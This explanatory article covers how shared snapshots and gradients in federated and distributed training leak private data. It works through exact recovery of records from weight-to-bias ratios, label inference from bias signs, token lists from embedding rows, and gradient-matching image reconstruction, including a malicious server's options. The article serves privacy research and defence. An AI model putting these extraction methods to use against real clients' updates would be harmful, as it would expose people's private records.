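# What a Model's Snapshots Reveal About Its Training Data in Distributed and Federated Training

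## How a model is trained in steps, and who sees the steps

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training program sets these numbers by running the model on examples, comparing its answers with the right ones, changing the parameters slightly, and repeating this many thousands of times. A snapshot, also called a checkpoint, is the full set of parameters at one moment of training. When a company trains a model on its own machines, the intermediate snapshots normally stay inside the company. In distributed and federated training, several machines, phones or whole organisations share the work, so they have to send each other snapshots or the changes between them. Each change depends on the examples used to compute it, so somebody who has the snapshots from before and after a step can subtract one from the other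 and try to work back to the examples. Since the late 2010s, researchers have inferred private facts about individuals in this way, and in some settings have recovered whole photographs and sentences.

### One step

A model with two parameters is enough to show what a step does. Suppose a courier firm predicts a delivery's time in minutes from its distance $x$ in kilometres, using the formula $\hat{y} = wx + c$, where the parameters $w$ and $c$ start at 2 and 1. For a past delivery of 3 km that took 10 minutes, the model predicts 7. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the squared error, $(7-10)^2 = 9$.

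The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. For the squared error, the two entries are $2(\hat{y}-y)x$ and $2(\hat{y}-y)$, which here are −18 and −6. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.01$, the parameters become 2.18 and 1.06, and the prediction improves from 7 to 7.6 minutes.

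Training programs rarely use one example at a time. They average the gradients of a batch of examples and take one step with the average. Add a second delivery, 1 km in 2 minutes. Its gradient at the starting parameters is (2, 2), the average of the two gradients is (−8, −2), and the step leads to 2.08 and 1.02. Written for any model, with $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $L(b_t;\theta)$ for the average loss on the batch $b_t$, the step is

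$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(b_t;\theta_{t-1}).$$

This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" because the program draws the batches at random). Developers mostly train large models with refinements of SGD that also use information from earlier steps, but each update still depends on the gradient of the loss on the current batch.

### Sharing the work

One reason to split training across machines is speed. In a datacentre, each machine can compute gradients on its own batch while a central machine combines them, and a model too big for one machine can be divided among several. Any machine may read any part of the data. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) classifies this setup as parallel computing and reserves the term "collaborative learning" for cases where each participant's data must remain private to its owner.

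That case became prominent through McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that gave federated learning its name. The paper focused on phones, where the data that would most improve a keyboard or photo app are the owner's photos and everything they type, including passwords and messages. A company has good reasons not to collect these data in one place. Hospitals and banks have a similar problem on a larger scale, and often face legal restrictions as well. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list uses that include next-word prediction in Gboard (Google's Android keyboard), speech recognition for Apple's Siri, medical records at several hospitals and fraud detection across banks.

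In a federated round of the courier model, the two deliveries are on different phones. The server broadcasts the current parameters, (2, 1), to both. Each phone computes a gradient on its own delivery, (−18, −6) on one and (2, 2) on the other, and uploads it. The server averages the uploads to (−8, −2), takes the step, and broadcasts the new parameters, (2.08, 1.02), at the start of the next round. A single machine with both deliveries in one batch would have reached the same parameters, but here the server never held either delivery.

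Real rounds differ mainly in scale and messiness. According to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a phone typically checks in only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server picks 50 to 5,000 of these phones for each round and stops waiting for slow ones once enough results are in. Training a good model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. This is the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always available and can take part in every round.

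The version in which each client sends the result of one gradient computation is FedSGD, short for federated SGD. It is slow, because a phone computes quickly and uploads slowly. McMahan and colleagues therefore proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg. Each client takes several SGD steps on its own data and only then reports, and the server averages the resulting models,

$$\theta_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_t^k,$$

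where $\theta_t^k$ is the model that client $k$ arrived at, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds and $n$ is the total. A client that goes through its data $E$ times in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps before it reports; with 600 images, 20 passes and batches of 10, that is 1,200 steps behind one upload. The saving was large. On ten million social-network posts, which the researchers grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated clients, a next-word model reached 10.5 per cent accuracy after 820 rounds of FedSGD and after 35 rounds of FedAvg.

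A FedSGD upload is a gradient at parameters the server knows, whereas a FedAvg upload adds up gradients from several local steps, and only the client has seen the parameters at which it computed the gradients after the first. If the first phone in the courier example takes two local steps, its parameters go from (2, 1) through (2.18, 1.06) to (2.324, 1.108). The server knows where the phone started, so it can work out the total change of (0.324, 0.108), but it never receives the intermediate parameters.

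### Four observers

Whoever runs the server sees the most. It holds the snapshot it broadcast and, unless something hides them, each client's update separately. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on reconstruction attacks, assumes the server also knows the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local steps, which is reasonable because the server usually hands out the training program. Researchers call a server "honest but curious" if it follows the protocol but studies what it receives, which clients cannot detect. A malicious server sends out a model altered to make the clients' updates reveal more. According to Daly and colleagues, phones in Google's earlier federated system uploaded gradients that the server could access directly, so Google added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

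A fellow client sees less. It knows its own contribution and receives the averaged model at the start of each round it takes part in. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) had such a client save consecutive snapshots, take the difference and subtract its own contribution, which leaves the combined update of all the other participants. If there is only one other participant, this is that participant's update, but in a larger group the client may learn that something is true of the others' data without being able to tell whose data it is.

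How often a client gets consecutive snapshots depends on the setting. Hospitals that join every round get all of them, but phones do not. By Daly and colleagues' figures for the earlier system, a phone helping to train one English keyboard model for 5,000 rounds would take part at most 8 times, with at least 561 rounds between participations. It could only compare snapshots separated by hundreds of rounds, each involving thousands of other phones. Someone who controlled many phones would get snapshots that were closer together.

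The public sees only the snapshots that developers choose to post, and some developers now post many. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of open language models, comes with 386 full training states, most of them 40 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also makes its major intermediate checkpoints available. Posted snapshots are usually far apart. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which studies models as they train, lists the versions it used: for the open model family Pythia, these include the consecutive steps 0, 1 and 2 but are 10,000 steps apart later in the run, and all the released versions of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters are 60 steps apart. The developers of SwaFlow and Apertus also publish their training data, so there is little left to infer from the snapshots. Posted snapshots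 raise a privacy question when the training data are supposed to stay private.

The weakest observer can only send text to two versions of a model and compare the answers, without seeing the parameters. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, define this observer as one that gets from each version the probability of every possible next token after any sequence of tokens. They describe three ordinary ways to become one. A keyboard maker retrains its model on newer text and ships the new version to phones that still have the old one. A company fine-tunes a public language model on its own email, and every employee can query the tuned model and download the original. Or a company retrains its model without the data of a person who asked for deletion, and the retraining lets somebody with a copy of the old model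 look for what was removed.

### Three things to find out

At most, an observer can recover a training example itself, such as a photo, a sentence or a medical record. Researchers call this reconstruction, or gradient inversion when the starting point is a gradient or an update. Melis and colleagues count a result as a leak about the training data only if it reveals more about the examples used than about others of their kind. For instance, a model that recognises faces as male or female can be used to generate a generic female face, but this isn't a leak about the training data, because the face shows what the class looks like and would be much the same whichever women were in the training photos.

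Membership inference has a narrower goal, which is to decide whether an example the observer already has was in the training set. This alone can be harmful. If a model was trained on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The same test also has benign uses, such as showing that a company trained on records it had no right to use.

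Property inference falls between the two. It means learning something about a batch, or about one participant's whole dataset, that is unrelated to the model's task. Melis and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration. Their attacker is a fellow client who has some data with the property and some without it. At each snapshot, the attacker computes gradients on batches of both sorts, trains a simple classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to the update it observes from the others. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random batch with the property above a random batch without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

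With two participants and a model that learned only to tell men from women, the attacker could pick out the batches made up of photos of black people with an AUC of 1.0, although race and gender were practically uncorrelated in the data. In another photo collection, the attacker could detect whether a particular person was in a batch with an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people tested, even when half of the batch showed other people. The attacker could also tell when a person's photos were in use. One person's photos were in the other participant's data during iterations 0 to 500 and again from 1,500 to 2,000, and the classifier's scores for that person were high only then. Scores were very low for a third person, who never appeared in the data.

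These conditions favour an attacker. The two parties held equal shares of the data, and in the main experiments half of the target's batches had the property. On the image tasks, the AUC fell once there were more than a dozen or so participants, but on text the attack could still recognise many online reviewers' writing among 30 participants.

The underlying idea is older than federated learning. In 2011, *You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, inferred individual people's transactions from changes in websites' public recommendations. Such a site keeps a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked. When a customer buys a new book, its link to every other book in her record gets slightly stronger. An observer who knows a few of her purchases can compare the table, or the public "customers also bought" lists, at two moments. If the same title climbs in the lists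 of several books she is known to own, she has probably bought it. The method required no hacking and succeeded even though each update of the site mixed hundreds or thousands of transactions. On LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books, it made 58 inferences per user at 50 per cent accuracy, or 6 per user at 90 per cent. It worked best on people with unusual tastes.

### "The data stays on your device"

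Federated learning was introduced with a privacy argument, which much of the later research has tested. McMahan and colleagues based the argument on data minimisation. The server does not need the raw data; "only this update is communicated", and the update can be discarded after use. The server also does not need to know who sent it, so clients could upload anonymously. The update can never contain more information than the data it came from, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, and will "generally contain much less". *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), Google's post announcing the method, put the case more bluntly, telling phone owners that "all the training data remains on your device" and describing the approach as "ensuring privacy".

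The research paper was more careful than the announcement. It acknowledged that the server must still be trusted to some extent and that the benefit depends on what the updates contain. It also said that cryptography and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect an output) could give stronger guarantees. The announcement described secure aggregation, which Google had designed but not yet deployed.

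The theorem shows only that an update can contain no more information than the client's data, so an update that revealed all of the data would satisfy it. It therefore does not support the phrase "much less". The size of the update does not support the phrase either. In the next-word experiment, each client held at most 5,000 words and returned a model with 4,950,544 parameters, which leaves ample room for a record of what the client typed. Only a proof or an experiment can show whether the update contains such a record and whether anyone can extract it.

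McMahan and colleagues had already noted, in a footnote, one case where a client's upload reveals its data. Suppose the model's inputs are the words present in a text, each with its own parameters, and the client uploads the total gradient over everything its owner has typed. Words the owner never used get a gradient of zero, so the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner did use. McMahan and colleagues expected the sum of many gradients from a dense network, where almost every example affects almost every parameter, to be a harder target, though they did not rule out attacks on that either.

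## What algebra proves about one published update

An SGD step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, from the old snapshot. Anyone who holds the old and new snapshots and knows the learning rate can run the step backwards:

$$\nabla L(b_t;\theta_{t-1})=\frac{\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t}{\eta}.$$

The courier firm's model went from (2, 1) to (2.18, 1.06) in one step on the 3 km delivery, at a learning rate of 0.01. Subtracting the new parameters from the old gives (−0.18, −0.06), and dividing by 0.01 gives the gradient, (−18, −6). A developer who publishes a snapshot after every plain SGD step therefore also publishes the gradient of every batch.

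In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission*, Phong and Phuong (2018) used this subtraction to criticise a system that Phong and others had designed the year before. In that system, clients encrypt their gradients so that the server can't read them. But if the server colludes with a few clients, the colluders know the parameters before and after an update and can subtract to get the honest clients' gradients.

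In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) checked the formula on an actual training step. Their model sorts hand-drawn sketches into ten classes, and the client trains only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters. They recorded the gradient inside the client, ran one SGD step at a learning rate of 0.01, and then computed the gradient again from the change in the parameters. The mean squared difference was 0.0 for both the weights and the biases.

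With several clients that each take one step at the same learning rate, the subtraction gives the gradient of their pooled batch. A client that took part can then remove its own share, as Melis and colleagues' attacker did. Let $G$ be the average gradient that it computes from two successive broadcasts, $G_{\text{own}}$ its own gradient and $c$ the number of clients, all with equal weight. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, write the average gradient of the others as

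$$R=\frac{c\,G-G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

In the two-phone courier round, $G$ was (−8, −2), and the phone with the 1 km delivery had computed the gradient (2, 2). Its owner can calculate the other phone's gradient as $2\times(-8,-2)-(2,2)=(-18,-6)$. Dividing −18 by −6 then gives the distance of the other phone's delivery, 3 km.

### A record from a ratio

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number in the layer's input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, its bias. Neuron $i$ computes

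$$z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+b_i,$$

and its weights and bias affect the loss only through $z_i$. By the chain rule of calculus,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient leaves $x_j$. A step changes each parameter by $-\eta$ times its gradient, so the learning rate cancels too, and the observer can work directly with the changes between snapshots:

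$$\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{\Delta b_i}=x_j.$$

In the courier model, the weight rose by 0.18 and the bias by 0.06. Dividing the first by the second gives 3, the distance in kilometres. This works because the bias acts like a weight on an input that always equals 1, so a weight that moved three times as far must have had an input of 3.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an earlier collaborative training system, in which clients shared gradients, could leak the clients' data to an honest-but-curious server. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* credits them with the ratio for a single neuron.

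A slightly larger example shows how much the two snapshots give away. A clinic trains a linear model that predicts a risk score from three standardised blood measurements. The loss is $\tfrac12(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the prediction and $y$ the true score. The old snapshot has weights $w=(0.2,\,0.1,\,-0.3)$ and bias $b=0.4$, and the learning rate is 0.1. One patient's record is $x=(3,\,-1,\,2)$ with $y=1$. The model predicts

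$$p=0.6-0.1-0.6+0.4=0.3,$$

an error of −0.7. The gradient is the error times the input for the weights, (−2.1, 0.7, −1.4), and the error itself for the bias, −0.7. The new snapshot has $w=(0.41,\,0.03,\,-0.16)$ and $b=0.47$.

An observer who subtracts the old snapshot from the new one gets changes of (0.21, −0.07, 0.14) in the weights and 0.07 in the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (3, −1, 2), the patient's blood measurements. To recover the score, the observer also needs the learning rate, 0.1. Dividing the bias change by the learning rate gives 0.7, so the prediction was 0.7 too low. The old snapshot predicts 0.3 for this record, so the true score is 1. Without the learning rate, the observer still knows that the score was above 0.3, because the bias rose. If the score were a yes-or-no diagnosis coded as 1 or 0, that would be enough to show it was 1.

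*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for networks with several layers. It covers a fully connected layer with a bias that has only other fully connected layers before it, with or without biases. The proof works backwards from the layer with the bias, where the bias gradients are the derivatives $\partial L/\partial z_i$. Dividing the weight gradients by these gives the layer's input. The observer knows the layer's weights and can use them to turn the same derivatives into the derivative of the loss with respect to that input. Since this input is also the previous layer's output, the new derivative takes the place of that layer's bias gradients. Dividing the previous layer's weight gradients by it gives that layer's input, and so on back to the record. The result doesn't depend on the loss function or on what comes after the layer with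 the bias.

The proof requires that, in each of these layers, the loss has a non-zero derivative with respect to at least one output. This condition fails if the model predicts an example perfectly, since the gradient is then zero everywhere. Individual neurons can also have zero gradients, because many networks follow each neuron with a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains that a neuron is usable only if the example makes its $z_i$ positive, since otherwise the weight and bias gradients are both zero. One active neuron is enough, and layers often have hundreds or thousands. A single layer without a bias still reveals the proportions of its input. In the clinic's model, the weight changes alone show that the measurements were in the ratio 3 : −1 : 2, so knowing any one of them would determine the other two.

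For most image models, the bigger restriction is that the ratio gives the input of the fully connected layer, which is the image only if that layer comes first. As Geiping and colleagues note, image classifiers rarely start with a fully connected layer, though many end with one. The observer then gets a list of numbers that the earlier layers computed from the image. This list usually contains some information about the image, but recovering the pixels takes a numerical search. A dishonest server can avoid this search because it chooses the model. It can put a fully connected layer at the front, or set the earlier layers' parameters so that the image passes through them unchanged.

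### Two records in one step

Suppose the clinic's batch also contains a second patient with record (1, 2, 0) and score 1.1. The old model predicts 0.8, an error of −0.3. The step uses the average of the two gradients, which is (−1.2, 0.05, −0.7) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. The ratio is now (2.4, −0.1, 1.4), which is neither patient's record. It is a mixture, 70 per cent the first patient and 30 per cent the second, in proportion to the errors:

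$$\frac{0.7\times(3,-1,2)+0.3\times(1,2,0)}{0.7+0.3}=(2.4,\,-0.1,\,1.4).$$

Batch size is therefore a poor measure of how well one person is hidden, because the record the model predicts worst dominates the update. If the second patient's score had been 0.8, exactly as the model predicted, that patient would have contributed nothing to the update, and the ratio would have equaled the first patient's record.

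A mixture can also lie outside the range of the records in it. In the courier round with both phones, the averaged gradient was (−8, −2), which gives a distance of 4 km, although the deliveries were 3 km and 1 km long. The model had predicted too little time for one delivery and too much for the other, so one record had a negative weight in the mixture. If the errors had cancelled exactly, the bias wouldn't have changed and the ratio would have been undefined.

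With a single neuron, the observer can't tell a mixture from a genuine record. Three weights and a bias give four numbers, and any four such numbers with a non-zero bias change fit some single patient's three measurements and score. With several neurons, the observer can check. If the step used one example, every active neuron's ratio is the same list of numbers. In a batch, the ratios generally differ, because each neuron has its own mixing weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, write neuron $i$'s ratio as

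$$\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{\Delta b_i}=\frac{\sum_k c_{ki}\,x_{kj}}{\sum_k c_{ki}},$$

where $k$ runs over the examples and $c_{ki}$ is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to $z_i$ for example $k$. With ReLU neurons, $c_{ki}$ is zero for every example that leaves neuron $i$ inactive. If only one example activates the neuron, the sums have one term each and the ratio is that example exactly, however large the batch, which gives attackers a place to start when they try to separate the rest.

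Some image models also publish a plain average of the batch. Their batch-normalisation layers rescale what passes through them, and for later use they keep running averages of it, which clients send along with the parameters. At the usual setting, the new running average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current batch's mean. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) solves this for the batch's mean,

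$$\mu^{\text{batch}}=10\,\mu^{(t)}-9\,\mu^{(t-1)},$$

which is exact when the client takes one local step and the observer knows the setting. For the clinic's two patients, the plain average would be (2, 0.5, 1). Together with the mixture (2.4, −0.1, 1.4), it would fix a straight line on which both patients' records must lie.

### A label from a sign

A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to a class's score is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class can have a negative derivative. If the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, the derivatives are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9.

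*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that this reveals the label of any single example. If the last layer has biases, their gradients are exactly these derivatives, so the observer looks for the one class whose bias rose in the step and doesn't need to know the learning rate. If it has no biases, the observer can use the weights. Each class's row of weight gradients is its derivative times the same list of inputs, so the correct class's row points the opposite way from all the others. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on how far training has gone. In 1,000 runs on each of three image collections, the largest with 5,749 classes, the rule found the label every time. An earlier attack that searched for the image and the label together found between 79.1 and 89.9 per cent of labels.

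Zhao and colleagues say that the method works only if the observer has a separate gradient for each example. In a batch, the bias gradient of a class is the sum of the probabilities that the model gave it, minus the number of examples that belong to it, divided by the batch size. A negative value still proves that the class is present, but a class with a positive value may be present too. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a batch of five sketches, one each of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The five lowest bias gradients belonged to square, triangle, circle, star and sun, so four of the five labels were right. The model had confidently classified the triangle as a line, which pushed the total probability for "line" slightly above 1 and its gradient to +0.0049. The gradient for "sun", which was not in the batch, was +0.0038. They recovered all five labels with a score that also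 counted the length of each class's row of weight gradients, but only when the weight on that extra term was between 0.00079 and 0.0188, which an attacker would have had to guess.

Perifanis and Pavlidis next pooled the sketches of several clients and estimated how often each class occurred, using typical gradients from public sketches for comparison. The estimate accounted for 87.5 per cent of the labels with one client and 75 per cent with five or ten, which is lower than the 80 per cent they would have scored by assuming equal numbers of every class. The attack was better at detecting missing classes. With two or more clients, it never assigned a sketch to either of the two classes that no client had drawn. They attribute the poor counts to the difficulty of the test sketches, most of which the model misclassified.

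They also tried to rebuild the five drawings from the update. Their search found sketches whose gradient matched the real one almost perfectly, but the sketches were textbook shapes. For example, the client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, and the attack returned a proper triangle. Measured pixel by pixel, the results were less accurate than a blank canvas. The attack couldn't recover the actual drawings because the trained layer was the last one, which receives only a 1,280-number summary of each drawing, and many different drawings of a star have nearly the same summary.

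### Words from the rows that moved

A language model's first layer, the embedding, is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses only the rows for the tokens in a text, so the rows that differ between two snapshots show which tokens were in the client's text. McMahan and colleagues had described this leak in their footnote.

Averaging clients' updates does little to prevent this, because another client's text can add rows to the list of changed ones but won't remove any, barring an exact cancellation. Shrikanth and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using a pooled update from four clients that each held 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. From the changed rows, they recovered 866 of the 921 different tokens in the text and no wrong ones. The other 55 probably appeared only at the end of sentences. The model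 predicts a final token but never reads it as input, so its row doesn't change.

The list has no order, and putting the words back into sentences takes much more work. It is also free of wrong tokens only in models with separate tables for reading and predicting. In GPT-2, Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 model, one table does both. Training the model to predict one token also adjusts the scores of all the others, so nearly every row of the shared table gets a non-zero gradient. For GPT-2, Shrikanth and colleagues worked around this by solving for the tokens that best explain the largest row changes. They recovered 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five of the tokens on their list were wrong. They point out that shared tables are standard in small models, the ones most likely to train on phones. A keyboard model with a shared table would leak its users' vocabulary less directly than Pythia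 does, though developers share the table to save memory, not to protect privacy.

### Other optimisers, more steps, fewer digits

All of these results assume one plain SGD step. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that the subtraction formula breaks with several local steps, momentum, adaptive optimisers, or learning rates that differ between clients. Some of these only add a term the observer can subtract, while others destroy information.

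Momentum is of the first kind. Instead of the latest gradient alone, the optimiser steps along a running total in which older gradients fade. The reference page for PyTorch's *SGD*, the version in a widely used training library, gives the rule as $v_t=\mu v_{t-1}+g_t$ and $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta v_t$ in its basic form, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ is often 0.9. Suppose the clinic trains on the first patient in one step and on the second in the next. The ratio for the second step is (2.59, −0.39, 1.59), mostly a leftover of the first patient. But the difference between the two earlier snapshots shows what the leftover is. With three consecutive snapshots and a constant learning rate,

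$$g_t=\frac{(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t)-\mu(\theta_{t-2}-\theta_{t-1})}{\eta}.$$

Applying this to the clinic's three snapshots recovers the second patient's record, (1, 2, 0), exactly. The learning rate again cancels in the ratio, so the observer needs to know only $\mu$. The first step has no leftover from earlier steps, so a client that restarts its optimiser each round and takes one local step is in effect taking a plain SGD step.

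Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. PyTorch's rule does this by adding $\lambda\theta_{t-1}$ to the gradient, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda=0.1$, which is larger than usual, the ratio for the clinic's first patient becomes (3.15, −1.08, 2.17). The observer has the old snapshot, so they can subtract the extra term, but only if they know the product of $\lambda$ and the learning rate. Weight decay also changes every embedding row, but the unused rows are easy to recognise because they all shrink by the same factor.

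Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models, loses far more. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. At the first step, the estimate consists of the current gradient alone, so the update is

$$\theta_0-\theta_1=\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ around $10^{-8}$. Unless a gradient is tiny, its parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta$, up or down. In the clinic's model, every weight and the bias would move by 0.1, and the ratio would be (1, −1, 1), the signs of the patient's measurements without their sizes. In exact arithmetic, $\epsilon$ would still give the sizes away, but for a gradient of 0.7 the trace is about one part in 70 million, less than a 32-bit number can hold. Later steps don't bring the sizes back. Multiplying all the gradients of one parameter by the same number leaves Adam's path practically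 unchanged, so the path can't reveal that number. A developer who publishes Adam's internal averages along with the parameters undoes this protection, because two consecutive versions of the gradient average give the exact gradient by the same kind of subtraction.

The leaks that depend only on signs or zeros survive Adam's first step. The correct label's bias still rises while the others fall, and unused embedding rows still don't move. Two attacks on text gave different results under Adam because they need different things from the update. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a server attacking clients that fine-tune a language model. When clients took one local step with Adam, the attack recovered every token of 16-token texts, as it did with SGD. At 32 tokens, it recovered 78 per cent with Adam and 79 per cent with SGD. Shrikanth and colleagues, whose attacker is a fellow client, recovered 100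 of 128 sentences when the server simply averaged the gradients and none when it passed the average through Adam. MineGrad compares the direction of what it extracts with a known list of token embeddings, so it can use a distorted copy. Shrikanth and colleagues accept a sentence only if its gradient fits the update at a consistent scale, and Adam removes the scale. They caution that their failure doesn't rule out an attack designed for the server's optimiser. A server that attacks its clients isn't hindered by its own optimiser, because it receives their updates before applying it.

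Several local steps are harder to undo than one, because the observer sees only their total. Phong and Phuong proved that, in this case, colluding participants can't recover a client's record unless they solve a system of non-linear equations. They argued that this should be hard because there are more unknown records than equations, but each equation they count is really one equation per model parameter. For their diabetes data, they count 30 unknown records against 20 equations. Each record has eight features and a label, which makes 270 unknown numbers. The model has 37,505 parameters, so a single upload gives 37,505 equations. These may still be hard to solve, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

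For a client with one record, the ratio works after any number of plain steps. The input to the first layer is the record itself, which stays the same while the parameters change, so every step adds a multiple of the same list. After two local steps, the courier's phone had changed the parameters by (0.324, 0.108), and the ratio is still 3 km. The server can then replay the two steps with different delivery times until the total change matches, which happens at 10 minutes. *DAGER* (2024), an attack on language models, relies on the same fact for the first layer and treats it as an approximation for later layers, whose inputs change as earlier layers' parameters change.

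With more records, the drift changes how they are mixed in the update. If one machine holds both courier deliveries and takes two steps on them, the ratio moves from 4 to 4.15, because the first step changes the errors that weight the second. *NL-SME* (2025) notes that the total update need not point in the same direction as the gradient at the old model, and *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the mismatch grows with the number of steps. When a FedAvg upload combines 1,200 steps, the subtraction gives only an average over the whole path, and an attacker has to guess the path as well as the data.

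Rounding also limits what can be recovered. If the clinic published its snapshots to one decimal place, the new weights would be (0.4, 0.0, −0.2) and the bias 0.5, and the ratio would be (2, −1, 1) instead of (3, −1, 2). Real snapshots are more precise, but the changes between them are smaller too. A common 16-bit format stores numbers near 0.7 in increments of about 0.004, so a snapshot in this format doesn't record a change below about 0.002. Perifanis and Pavlidis mention that rounding can also defeat the label rule. When a model is extremely confident in the correct class, the computer may round the probability to exactly 1, and the negative gradient that reveals the label becomes zero. Less precise arithmetic inside the computation seems to matter less. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences with full 32-bit arithmetic and 103 with a mode that multiplies matrices less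 precisely.

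## Experiments that rebuild images from an update

Most image models start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. The ratio from the previous section therefore does not reveal the image, and an attacker usually has to search for it.

### Searching for an image with the right gradient

An attacker who has no formula for turning a gradient back into an image can still try to rebuild the image by gradient matching. Anyone who holds the model can compute the gradient that a given image produces, so the attacker starts with random noise, computes its gradient, and measures how far it is from the real gradient. The attacker then calculates how that distance would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, shifts every pixel in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats the process with the improved image, often thousands of times. This resembles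 ordinary training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the data change.

For example, in the courier model, the server knows the parameters (2, 1) and has received the gradient (−18, −6). It guesses a delivery of 1 km that took 5 minutes. The model predicts 3 minutes, so this guess would give the gradient (−4, −4), whose squared distance from the real gradient is 14² + 2² = 200. This squared distance has a slope of 16 with respect to the kilometres and −64 with respect to the minutes. Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from the guess gives 0.84 km and 5.64 minutes, and the squared distance falls to 170. After a few hundred such steps, the guess settles at the true values, 3 km and 10 minutes. The first step moved the kilometres away from the true value because each step reduces the difference between the gradients, without using the true delivery.

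Two early papers established the method. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the image $x'$ and its label $y'$ together, by minimising the squared distance to the observed gradient $g$:

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\;\bigl\|\nabla L(x',y';\theta)-g\bigr\|^2.$$

Their observer receives one participant's gradient, either as the server or as a neighbouring machine in training without a server. They rebuilt handwritten digits, house numbers, small photos and faces, and described the results as almost identical to the originals. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack. That bound is loose, since at an error of 0.03 a typical pixel is off by 17 per cent of the brightness range.

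The network was also easy to attack. It was a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, with random weights. Zhu and colleagues had replaced its ReLUs with a smooth function, because the search has to differentiate the gradient and a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Batches were harder to rebuild because the average gradient doesn't depend on the order of the images. A batch of eight therefore has 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search converged too slowly until they adjusted one image at a time. The attack worked for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions up to 64 × 64 pixels.

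A year later, Geiping and colleagues attacked ordinary ReLU networks, including trained ones, as an honest-but-curious server. They argued that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the image, while its direction carries most of the information about what the image shows. They therefore matched directions:

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^n}\;1-\frac{\langle\nabla L(x,y;\theta),\,g\rangle}{\|\nabla L(x,y;\theta)\|\,\|g\|}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

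The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. TV, or total variation, is a sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and it favours smooth images over speckled ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much smoothness counts. The attacker no longer has to search for the label $y$, because the rule of Zhao and colleagues recovers it from the last layer.

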